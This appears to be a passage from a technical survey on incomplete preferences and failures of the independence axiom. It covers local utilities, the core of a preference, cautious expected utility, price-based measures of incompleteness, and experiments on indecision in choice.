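The definition gives no direct way to find these utilities, but Mark Machina had supplied the necessary tool in 1982. Suppose that a smooth function V represents a complete preference. Close to any lottery p, V behaves almost like an expected utility, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. Machina called the utility function in question the local utility at p. To find its value for an outcome x, the analyst mixes a small probability ε of x into p and measures how fast V changes:

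u_p(x) = limit of [V((1−ε)p + εx) − V(p)]/ε as ε approaches 0

Adding a constant to u_p makes no difference, because it changes the expectations of all lotteries equally.

Mean-variance preferences, which Harry Markowitz and James Tobin used in the 1950s to study investment, provide an example. Suppose that an investor values a lottery over sums from £0 to £100 at its mean minus 0.01 times its variance. The local utility at a lottery with mean μ is then

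x − 0.01(x − μ)²

At a sure £0, where μ = 0, this gives £50 a value of 25 and £100 a value of 0. At a sure £100, the values are 25 and 100. So the investor prefers £100 to £50 when either is certain, but prefers a 10 per cent chance of £50, worth 2.75, to a 10 per cent chance of £100, worth only 1.

Machina had used local utilities to study behaviour near each lottery. He showed, for instance, that an agent who prefers more money dislikes risk everywhere exactly when every local utility is increasing and concave. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that the local utilities together represent the core if V is continuous and has a local utility at every lottery. That is, the core ranks p at least as high as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every local utility u.

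The first half of the proof follows V along the straight line from q to p. At each point on the line, V changes at the rate E_p[u] − E_q[u], where u is the local utility at that point. If E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every local utility u, V never falls, so p is at least as good as q. The ranking on which all local utilities agree is therefore part of the agent's preference. It also satisfies independence, so it lies inside the core. For the second half, suppose the core ranks p at least as high as q. Then mixing a small amount of p into any lottery r leaves V at least as high as mixing in the same amount of q. Dividing both changes in V by the amount added, and letting that amount shrink to zero, gives E_p[u_r] ≥ E_q[u_r], where u_r is the local utility at r.

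For the investor, expanding the square turns the local utility into (1 + 0.02μ)x − 0.01x², apart from a constant. Every such function is a weighted average of the two at μ = 0 and μ = 100, so x − 0.01x² and 3x − 0.01x² are enough to represent the core. The first is higher at £50 than at £100 and the second is lower, so the core leaves the two sums unranked.

The theorem assumes one smooth function and therefore a complete preference. It extends to an incomplete preference represented by a known set of smooth functions. A comparison survives every mixture exactly when it does so under each function separately, so the local utilities of all the functions together represent the core. But the continuous functions in Levin's theorem may have kinks and no local utilities. A set of utilities still represents the core of such a preference, but the analyst cannot calculate that set from derivatives.

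### The core of the two-criterion agent

The two-criterion agent's functions are both smooth. For V₁, adding a little of outcome x to a lottery with value v changes the value in proportion to k(x)[u(x) − v], where k(x) is the weight of x. The average of this expression also decided comparisons with the benchmark B(v), so the local utility of m is the one found there:

0.75 − 0.5v

As v rises from 0 to 1, the utility of m falls from 0.75 to 0.25. V₂ adds only the value 0.4, which lies inside this range. Two expected utilities, one with m at 0.25 and the other with m at 0.75, therefore represent the agent's core.

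The core ranks m above B(α) only when α is at most 0.25, and below it only when α is at least 0.75. For each relation, the table gives the range of success rates over which the relation does not rank the operation against a lottery.

| Lottery | The agent's preference | The core |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5m + 0.5w | 0.200 to 0.300 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| m | 0.400 to 0.500 | 0.250 to 0.750 |
| 0.5m + 0.5b | none (equally good at 0.700) | 0.625 to 0.875 |
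| 0.2m + 0.8b | 0.864 to 0.880 | 0.850 to 0.950 |

The agent leaves a tenth of the triangle's area unranked against m, while the core leaves half unranked. But the analyst can safely use every core comparison inside any mixture. Since m is core-better than B(0.25), replacing m with B(0.25) never improves a lottery. The earlier substitution of B(0.4) for m produced false predictions.

The losses can be larger. Suppose a patient ranks every pair of lotteries and gives m a utility of 0.5 and a weight of 2, the largest that dominance permits. Her local utility for m is 1 − v, which takes every value from 0 to 1, so her core contains only the dominance comparisons.

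The core also hides why it leaves a pair unranked. A patient who uses V₁ alone has exactly the same core as the two-criterion agent, because V₂ contributed nothing to it. Yet she ranks every pair, and is indifferent between m and B(0.5). So does a patient with

V₃(p) = (0.25p_m + p_b)/(1 − 0.5p_m)

whose local utility for m rises from 0.25 to 0.75. V₁ and V₃ have the same core and both make m as good as B(0.5), but they depart from independence in opposite directions. V₁ values the even mixture of m and w at 0.3, and V₃ values it at about 0.17.

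Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the core as the rankings the agent is sure of. This interpretation fits an agent who violates independence because she finds some comparisons hard. It fits the V₁ patient less well, since she may be certain of all her rankings and care about more than expected utility. We can instead describe the core as the rankings that substitution preserves, which assumes nothing about her confidence.

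An analyst can also use the core to check whether a complete preference respects the unanimous judgments of a group. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the example of a firm that invests for shareholders who each maximise expected utility. The firm prefers whatever all of them prefer exactly when each of its local utilities is a weighted sum of their utilities, with nonnegative weights and perhaps an added constant. Suppose a doctor uses V₁ to choose for a couple who give m utilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Some of the doctor's local utilities give m a value outside that range, so the doctor will sometimes overrule both partners. For example, both partners consider 0.1m + 0.9b at least as good as B(0.93), but the doctor prefers B(0.93).

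### Checking infinitely many mixtures

A single mixture can show that a comparison lies outside the core, but no finite number of mixtures can show that it lies inside. The closed preorder R, built earlier from a finite list of answers, ranks only finitely many pairs of different lotteries, but a core comparison between two different lotteries requires infinitely many such rankings, one for each mixture. The core of R therefore relates each lottery only to itself, although R agrees with every answer on the list. If the analyst also assumes dominance, the core contains all dominance comparisons too.

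Testing a few mixtures can mislead her about whether the core ranks m above B(0.3). If she mixes both equally with b, the two-criterion agent prefers 0.5m + 0.5b to B(0.65). If she raises the share of b to 80 per cent, the agent still prefers 0.2m + 0.8b to B(0.86). The preference disappears only when the share of b exceeds six sevenths, as in the 90 per cent mixture at the start of this section.

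The mixtures that matter most are the hardest to judge. Local utilities describe what happens when the weight on p and q becomes very small, and the two mixtures are then almost identical. In the 90 per cent mixture, V₁ separates the lotteries by less than a fifth of a percentage point of success. A real patient could hardly perceive such a difference, so an analyst would learn little about her core from her answer. The analyst needs an axiom that makes it possible to place some comparisons in the core without testing them.

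### Cautious expected utility

David Dillenberger proposed such an axiom in 2010 for lotteries over money. Under negative certainty independence, if p is at least as good as a sure sum x, then p mixed with any q is at least as good as x mixed with q in the same proportion. So every comparison in which a lottery is at least as good as a sure sum belongs to the core. A comparison in favour of the sure sum may not belong to it, because mixing may remove the attraction of certainty.

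Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, found the representation of complete, continuous preferences that satisfy this axiom and favour more money. Let c(p, v) be the certainty equivalent of p under the utility function v, meaning the sure sum that v values as highly as p. The agent has a set W of utility functions and values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent:

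V(p) = inf c(p, v) over all v in W

To see why, let W represent the core and suppose the agent is indifferent between p and a sure sum x. By the axiom, the core ranks p at least as high as x, so p's certainty equivalent is not below x under any function in W. The lowest of these certainty equivalents also cannot be above x. If it were, the core would rank p at least as high as some larger sum y. The agent would then find p at least as good as y, and therefore better than x, which contradicts the indifference.

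In one of their examples, W contains u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8. The table gives the resulting certainty equivalents, in pounds, for the Allais lotteries used earlier to illustrate Yaari's theory.

| Lottery | Under u₁ | Under u₂ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of £4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of £3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
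| 20% chance of £4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

Comparing the lotteries by their lowest values produces the Allais choices. The two functions rank each pair in opposite ways, so the core leaves both pairs unranked, as independence requires. The cautious rule favours the sure sum because that sum has the same value under every function.

The representing set need not be unique, because adding a function that never gives the lowest certainty equivalent leaves V unchanged. But Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the smallest representing set, up to averages and limits, represents the core.

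The analyst can now learn part of the core from a finite list of answers. Suppose the agent considers an even chance of £0 or £10,000 exactly as good as a sure £3,500. The analyst can then exclude every utility function under which the lottery is worth less than £3,500. The remaining functions include all those in the smallest set, so any comparison on which they agree is in the core. More answers exclude more functions, but recovering the smallest set exactly would take infinitely many answers unless the analyst assumes that the functions belong to a family with a few parameters.

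This depends on an axiom that the V₁ patient violates. She considers B(0.5) at least as good as m, but when she mixes both equally with w, she prefers the mixture that contains m. If the weight on m were below 1, the violation would occur in mixtures with b instead. In 2015 Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested the axiom in full, though they argued that the evidence for a special attraction to certainty was solid.

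Gul's theory of disappointment aversion satisfies negative certainty independence when β is not negative, so it must have a cautious representation. In *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2018) showed that the theory's own local utilities provide the set. A lottery's value can then be found by taking the lowest certainty equivalent across these utilities, instead of solving an equation with the value on both sides. Suppose that β = 1, that a lottery gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 1, and that sure outcomes exist at every utility in between. The local utilities at levels 0.2 and 0.6 both make the lottery as good as a sure outcome with utility 0.4. The local utility at level 1/3 gives the lowest result, 1/3, which matches the solution to the original equation. The same method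 works for a betweenness preference exactly when it satisfies negative certainty independence. No finite set of functions is enough unless the preference satisfies full independence.

### From an incomplete preference to a complete one

The cautious rule also arises from completing an incomplete preference. Suppose an agent must choose between lotteries of money that she does not rank, and her incomplete preference satisfies independence and continuity and favours more money. A cautious completion keeps all her comparisons and, whenever she does not find a lottery at least as good as a sure sum, makes the sure sum at least as good as the lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that exactly one such completion exists. It ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent under the utility functions that represent the incomplete preference.

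An observer cannot always recover an incomplete preference from its cautious completion. Suppose that an agent's incomplete preference has two utility functions, √x and x. The certainty equivalent under √x is never higher than under x, so the cautious completion maximises the expectation of √x. That completion satisfies independence and its core ranks every pair of lotteries, so the agent's choices no longer show any incompleteness. The completion also loses some strict preferences, since it treats two lotteries with the same expected square root as equally good even if one has a higher mean.

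The rule also requires every lottery to have an equally good sure outcome, which is not the case for the patient with outcomes w, m and b. In 2002, Maccheroni proposed using the lowest expected utility instead. For the two-criterion agent's core, the function that assigns 0.25 to m always gives the lowest value, so this rule uses only that function. It restores completeness and independence but reproduces neither V₁ nor the agent's original preference.

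Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice*, give up transitivity instead of independence. In their model, an agent with several possible probability distributions judges option f at least as good as option g only if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under all of them. But she is willing to choose f over g if f's expected utility is at least as high under at least one. They illustrate the resulting intransitivity with a shopper from a textbook by David Kreps who prefers 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine to 3 cans and 10 bottles, but ranks neither against 20 cans and 6 bottles. She may then choose 3 cans and 10 bottles over 20 and 6, and on another occasion 20 and 6 over 4 and 11.

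An observer can still recover the incomplete judgments from these choices, provided that the outcomes do not include both a best and a worst. The observer keeps the comparison of f with g only if the agent would choose over g anything she would choose over f, and would reject in favour of f anything she would reject in favour of g. The comparisons that remain form what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the transitive core.

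In *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) combine the two kinds of core for agents who violate both transitivity and independence. They first take the transitive core and then keep the comparisons in it that still hold under every mixture. Reversing the two steps can give a different relation. Their definition also requires the original preference to be transitive whenever one of the two comparisons in a chain belongs to the core. Without this requirement, a largest transitive part that satisfies independence may not exist.

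The complete but intransitive preference built from t and t² ranks a sure 0.5 at least as high as an even chance of 0 or 1, and that gamble at least as high as a sure 0.6. Neither comparison belongs to the rational core, because either one, combined with the other, would rank a sure 0.5 at least as high as a sure 0.6, which the agent denies. The preference for 0.6 over 0.5 remains in the core. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok suggest using the rational core as a partial guide to what is good for an agent whose choices conflict. They also prove that, under a mild monotonicity condition, preference reversals cannot occur within it.

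### Completing a core together with recorded choices

An analyst may know part of an agent's core and also have a list of choices from which she cannot infer further rankings by independence. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, ask when some complete preference agrees with both. They require this preference to be convex, meaning that if p is at least as good as q, so is every mixture of the two. Cautious expected utility and betweenness always satisfy this condition.

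Quah and Tang's test starts from any finite set of lotteries. The analyst adds all mixtures of its members, then every lottery she knows is at least as good as something already included, and keeps repeating both steps. The set passes if, for at least one original member, the enlarged set contains nothing she knows is strictly worse. This condition is necessary because under any convex completion some original member is worst, and everything added is at least as good as that member. Quah and Tang prove that a convex completion exists exactly when every finite set passes.

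Suppose the analyst knows that a patient's core includes every comparison on which the utilities 0.25 and 0.75 for m agree. Injections give b with probability 0.4, m with probability 0.3 and w otherwise. The patient says she strictly prefers both m and B(0.5) to the injections.

| Lottery | m at 0.25 | m at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Injections | 0.475 | 0.625 |
| m | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| B(0.5) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
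| Even mixture of m and B(0.5) | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The core ranks neither m nor B(0.5) against the injections, so each answer is acceptable on its own, but no convex completion allows both. Under convexity, the even mixture of m and B(0.5) would be at least as good as the worse of the two. The core ranks the injections at least as high as that mixture, so the injections would also be at least as good as the worse of the two. This contradicts her strict preference for both m and B(0.5) over the injections.

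A core contains infinitely many comparisons, but Quah and Tang show that the analyst only has to test sets of lotteries that appear on the better side of a recorded answer. She starts with all such lotteries together, removes each one that could be the worst, and repeats the test on the rest. A convex completion exists if she eventually removes them all, but not if a round removes nothing while lotteries remain. With ten such lotteries, she needs at most ten rounds instead of a separate test for each of the 1,023 possible sets.

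If a completion exists and only finitely many lotteries appear on the better side, some function represents a completion whose upper contour sets are all closed and convex. This guarantees a best option in any compact set of lotteries. The function can also be continuous if the list contains finitely many answers, all strict, and finitely many utilities represent the known part of the core. The patient meets all these conditions if she withdraws her answer about B(0.5).

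The test does not select a single completion. Before she gives either answer about the injections, V₁ and the expected utility that assigns m a value of 0.3 are both convex completions of the known part of her core, but V₁ ranks m above B(0.4) and the expected utility ranks it below.

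## Measuring incomplete preferences directly by prices, 2006 to 2026

Finding an agent's core from a finite list of answers requires another axiom. In 2017 Chambers and colleagues proposed measuring the preference itself, in money, instead of looking for utility functions. They suspected that economists had run so few experiments on incompleteness because the theory had few testable implications. The journal *Economic Theory* published the work in 2021 as *Incomplete preferences, willingness to pay, and willingness to accept*.

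Their gambles pay a sum of money in each state of the world, and the probabilities of the states are unknown. They assume that preferences are reflexive, transitive and continuous, and that more money in any state is better.

### Two prices for each pair of gambles

Two prices compare a gamble f with a gamble g. The first, t(f, g), is the largest amount that the analyst can take from f in every state while the subject still finds f at least as good as g. The second, b(f, g), is the largest amount that the analyst can add to f in every state while the subject still finds g at least as good as f. Both prices can be negative. If t(f, g) = −0.5, f needs an extra 0.5 in every state before the subject finds it at least as good as g. If b(f, g) = −0.5, f has to lose 0.5 in every state before the subject finds g at least as good as f.

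A utility function scores each gamble by itself, but these prices measure how far f is above or below g in sure money. The distance from f to another gamble may differ, and without independence no general rule connects the two distances.

The signs of the prices determine the ranking. If the subject finds f at least as good as g, then no money has to be added to f, so t(f, g) ≥ 0. Conversely, if t(f, g) ≥ 0, then f pays at least as much in every state as f − t(f, g), which is at least as good as g. By transitivity, f is at least as good as g. The same reasoning shows that g is at least as good as f exactly when b(f, g) ≥ 0.

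Now suppose the analyst adds various sure amounts to f. If she adds −t(f, g) or more, the result is at least as good as g. If she adds b(f, g) or less, g is at least as good as the result. The subject leaves the amounts in between unranked, and the width of this gap is −[t(f, g) + b(f, g)]. The width cannot be negative, because g would then be at least as good as one version of f, which paid more in every state than another version that was itself at least as good as g. Two tests follow:

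- The subject does not rank f and g exactly when the product of the two prices is positive. Their sum is never positive, so a positive product means that both prices are negative.
- Her preferences are complete exactly when the two prices sum to zero for every pair.

Chambers and colleagues set utility functions aside, but their prices supply a multi-utility representation, which consists of the functions b(f, ·), one for each f. If g is at least as good as g′, then g is also at least as good as every version of f that g′ is at least as good as, so b(f, g) ≥ b(f, g′) for every f. Conversely, if b(f, g) ≥ b(f, g′) for every f, then taking f = g′ gives b(g′, g) ≥ b(g′, g′) = 0, so g is at least as good as g′. Each function b(f, ·) combines many of the step functions u_z, because b(f, g) is how much money the analyst can add to f before g stops being at least as good.

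### A subject with three assets

Chambers and colleagues' imagined subject, who holds (1, 1), gives these prices for f = (0, 2), g = (1, 1) and h = (2, 0).

| Asset | t(·, g) | b(·, g) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The product for f is positive, so she does not rank f against g. She prefers h to g, but the prices for h also show that her preferences are incomplete, because those prices do not sum to zero. If h were 0.25 lower in each state, she would no longer rank it against g. An analyst can therefore detect incompleteness from a pair that the subject ranks.

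The gap can be no wider than the largest state-by-state difference between the two assets' payments minus the smallest. For f and g these differences are 1 and −1, so the limit is 2, and her gap of 1 is half of it. A subject whose gap reached the limit would accept an exchange only if she lost no money in either state.

Adding 0.5 to f gives (0.5, 2.5), the first of three payoff pairs that determine which assets are at least as good as g in the most cautious reconstruction. The second prices determine which assets are no better than g. An asset is no better only if it pays no more in either state than one of the pairs (−0.5, 1.5), (1, 1) and (1.5, −0.5). The reconstruction leaves all other assets unranked against g. If the analyst also assumes that mixtures of assets at least as good as g are at least as good as g, then (1.5, 0.5) qualifies too, because it is a mixture of g and h. With this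 assumption, finding the price of any new asset is a small linear programming problem.

These answers also violate independence. Moving from f to g adds 1 in the first state and takes 1 from the second, and so does moving from g to h. Under independence, she would have to accept both changes or neither, but she finds h at least as good as g and does not find g at least as good as f. Prices can therefore test both axioms on one person. However, a mixture here averages payments, so someone who maximises expected utility can also violate independence if her utility is not linear in money.

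### Why certainty equivalents are not enough

One sure sum per gamble is enough to determine the ranking of gambles only when preferences are complete. When they are incomplete, even knowing both ends of the range of sure sums that are unranked against each gamble is not enough.

Suppose a subject ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if its expected payment is at least as high for every probability of the first state from 0.25 to 0.75. The gambles (0.1, 2.1) and (2.1, 0.1), written as payments in the first and second states, are both worth between 0.6 and 1.6 in sure money. The first is better than (0, 2) because it pays 0.1 more in each state. The second is unranked against (0, 2) because its expected payment is 0.9 lower if the first state has probability 0.25, and 1.1 higher if that probability is 0.75. Since the two gambles have the same range of values in sure money, the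 analyst can distinguish these cases only by pricing each gamble directly against (0, 2).

### How weaker axioms reduce the number of prices

Without a further axiom, the analyst has to measure prices separately for each reference gamble. Prices against g give at most some limits on prices against g′, through transitivity and the assumption that more money is better.

If gambles have two states and pay whole pounds from £0 to £100, there are 10,201 possible reference gambles. Adding sure sums or rescaling may take payments outside these limits. Adding a sure sum to f raises t(f, g) by the same sum, so one price covers all gambles with the same difference between their two payments. That leaves 200 prices for each reference gamble, or 2,040,200 in total. The analyst doesn't need to measure b(f, g) separately, because she can derive it from t once she knows t for every pair in both orders.

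| Axiom | Prices to find |
|---|---|
| None | 2,040,200 |
| Adding the same sure sum to both gambles preserves their ranking | 40,200 |
| Multiplying all payments by the same positive number also preserves it | 24,350 |
| Betweenness alone | 20,400 |
| Independence | 2 |

Under the sure-sum axiom, t(f, g) equals b(g, f), and adding the same sum to f and g changes neither price. From the subject's prices against (1, 1), the analyst can therefore predict those against (2, 2), which should be −1.5 and 0.5 for f and −1 and 0.5 for h. Any other answer is evidence against the axiom. By rescaling, the analyst can also predict that the prices of (0, 4) against (2, 2) should both be −1, twice those of f against g.

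Betweenness makes prices shrink in proportion as f moves towards g. The gamble halfway between them, (0.5, 1.5), should therefore have two prices against g of −0.25 each. The two-way definition of betweenness used by Chambers and colleagues implies this exact figure, though they give only a lower bound. One price on each side of g is then enough when there are two states. With more states, no fixed number of prices is always enough, because a gamble can differ from g in infinitely many directions.

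If payments have no limits, betweenness and the sure-sum axiom together imply independence. Under betweenness, the gambles at least as good as g form a cone with its tip at g. Under the sure-sum axiom, adding a sure sum to g shifts this cone without changing its shape. For any other gamble g′, a large enough sum makes g better than g′, so by transitivity the shifted cone lies inside the cone at g′. Because the cones extend without limit, every direction in the first must also belong to the second. Exchanging g and g′ shows that the directions are the same, so the subject has one cone of preferred directions everywhere. An analyst who wants to allow for failures of independence over unlimited sums therefore has to choose between the two axioms.

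### A set of probabilities at each gamble

Machina described a smooth preference near each lottery by a local utility. Chambers and colleagues similarly describe an incomplete preference near each gamble by a set of probabilities, which they derive from the slopes of the price functions. When t(·, g) is smooth at f, each state has a rate at which a small extra payment in that state changes the price. No rate is negative, because more money is better, and the rates add up to one, because a sure extra pound raises the price by exactly one pound. The rates therefore have the form of a probability distribution.

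Price functions often have kinks, where no single slope exists. The Clarke derivative at a gamble f instead uses the slopes at nearby gambles. The limits of these slopes as the gambles approach f, together with all averages of those limits, form a set of probability distributions. To first order, the value of a small change from f is its lowest expected payment over this set.

In the most cautious reconstruction of the subject's preferences, the set at (1, 1) contains every distribution. If the analyst assumes that the gambles at least as good as g form a convex set, it contains only the distributions that give the first state a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. For the second price function's set, the corresponding assumption about the gambles that g is at least as good as gives a range of 0.25 to 0.75 for that probability. Chambers and colleagues prove that the two sets at a gamble always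 overlap. Under independence, the two sets are equal and are the same at every gamble, as in Bewley's model.

The gap between the two prices is a better test of incompleteness than the size of the set, because complete preferences with kinks can also produce a large set. A cautious person who values each gamble by its lowest expected payment over several distributions has such preferences.

### Prices and choices

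All this requires people to give prices that match their choices, and they often do not. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues of two programmes for cleaning a polluted beach. One cleaned the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and the other cleaned it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between them, 48 per cent chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12 per cent of cases.

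Cailloux and Destercke take such reversals as evidence that people lack a settled ranking. The reversals also suggest that asking people for a price may measure a different preference from offering them a choice. A safer method is to find each price through a series of choices between g and f with different amounts added or removed.

A gap between buying and selling prices also has several possible explanations. *Completing incomplete preferences* (Qiu, 2015) derives the gap from the way people fill in preferences they lack, and reports experimental results consistent with that model. But someone who is simply attached to what she owns could give the same prices.

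### Experiments that let people postpone or randomise

Most experiments have used choices instead of prices. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let subjects choose between lotteries or pay a small cost to postpone the choice. A subject who knows which lottery she prefers gains nothing by waiting, so they counted postponement as indecision. They found that preferences were significantly incomplete and that risk aversion was broadly robust to this incompleteness. But a subject may also pay to wait because she likes keeping her options open, even if she could rank them today.

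In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) used a similar method with headsets instead of lotteries. About 35 per cent of their subjects paid to defer at least one choice, and subjects who could defer chose more consistently than those who had to choose at once. For most subjects who deferred, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation.

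Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, gave subjects a series of choices between a risky prospect with known odds and an ambiguous one with unknown odds. The risky prospect varied in quality across choices, and subjects could also let a random device choose. A person with complete preferences can be indifferent between the ambiguous prospect and at most one of the risky prospects, so repeated use of the device suggests incompleteness. She might also use it repeatedly to hedge, but not if her preferences satisfy certainty independence. About half of the subjects made choices that violate completeness, certainty independence or both.

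*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports a second experiment, designed to separate completeness from independence. It finds that about half of the subjects behaved as Faro's model of incomplete preferences predicts, and that probability weighting, mistakes or intransitive indifference could not explain the pattern. Because Faro's model allows violations of independence without requiring them, the result is evidence against completeness but does not show that the same subjects violated independence.

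### Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to rank gambles that paid according to whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. Each participant compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. One paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was, and the other paid $14 and $2 respectively. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that they did not know. In another part of the experiment, they faced the same 50 comparisons but had to pick a gamble each time.

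It was difficult to reward honest use of "I don't know". If that answer led to a random gamble, people who enjoy randomising would choose it too. Nielsen and Rigotti instead estimated each participant's preferences from her other answers, leaving out every "I don't know". They then paid out a gamble that, according to the estimate, she would choose in a question she never saw. Participants learned little about how the estimate worked, so nobody can prove that answering honestly was always in their interest. But two estimation methods produced similar answers, and 93 per cent of participants reported indifference when they compared a reference gamble with itself.

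Of the participants, 39 per cent said at least once that they did not know. Those who said so did it in an average of 3.3 out of 50 comparisons, so these answers made up about 3 per cent of all answers. The gambles that people could not rank lay further from the reference gamble than those they ranked equally with it, which suggests that people were not simply confusing the two answers.

Doubt about probabilities explained little of the reported incompleteness. Of the participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent reported incompleteness, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37 per cent still reported it. They concluded that people were mainly unsure of their tastes, which favours modelling incompleteness with a set of utility functions rather than a set of probabilities. This is also a reason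 not to interpret the local sets of Chambers and colleagues as a person's beliefs.

More complicated questions produced more incompleteness. In another treatment with 200 people, some payments were hidden behind symbols or complicated formulas, and 76 per cent of people said at least once that they did not know.

Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Of forced choices, 4.0 per cent were intransitive, compared with 1.7 per cent of strict rankings when people could decline to choose. In 14 per cent of the comparisons where a participant had stated a strict preference, she picked the other gamble when forced to choose. Counting these reversals as hidden incompleteness raises the share of people with incomplete preferences from 39 to 98 per cent.

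That higher figure alone is weak evidence of incomplete preferences. If everyone had complete preferences but slipped in 14 per cent of choices, almost everyone would still reverse at least once in more than 40 comparisons. The better evidence is that reversals were most common for the gambles that other participants said they could not rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. But difficult comparisons could cause both the slips and the doubts, even in people with complete preferences.

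### Estimates from other methods

Nielsen and Rigotti compare their result with earlier ones. In two experiments in the 1980s, Cohen and colleagues let subjects answer "I do not know", knowing that the experimenter would then choose for them, and about 10 per cent showed indecision. In 2015 Cubitt and colleagues let people mark the rows of a price list where they were unsure, although they still had to name a single switching point, and 87 per cent marked at least one row. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects randomise in any row of such a list, and between 50 and 75 per cent did so in a way consistent with incompleteness.

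These figures measure different things, because deferring costs money and admitting doubt does not. People may also randomise to hedge. In *Comparative incompleteness*, Karni and Viero (2023) propose measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are as a whole, and ways to elicit them. Comparing people would be easier with these measures than with the share who ever express doubt.

Choices made outside a laboratory are harder to use. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that when the analyst cannot control which sets of options people choose from, testing whether their choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard.

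### Testing both axioms on the same people

Nielsen and Rigotti tested their participants for dominance and transitivity but not for independence, which Nielsen has studied separately with Ritesh Jain in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*. Cettolin and Riedl came closer to testing independence, since their first experiment tested completeness and certainty independence jointly. Agranov and Ortoleva examined how the ranges over which their subjects randomised related to certainty bias, a pattern that conflicts with independence.

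In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a mechanism that identifies which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce. Any other choice reveals that the subject cannot rank the options. They found that when subjective expected utility could not explain a choice, flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain it either. Some apparent failures of independence may therefore be failures of completeness. This finding does not establish whether the comparisons those subjects can make obey independence.

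A more direct test would fit a theory that drops both axioms. Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered a plan for one in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*. Under the plan, subjects work through lists of choices between lotteries and can defer some of them, which gives a range of utilities instead of a single value. Feldman and Zhou then check how well Karni and Zhou's representation, a set of utility and weight functions, fits the answers. The registration reports no results.
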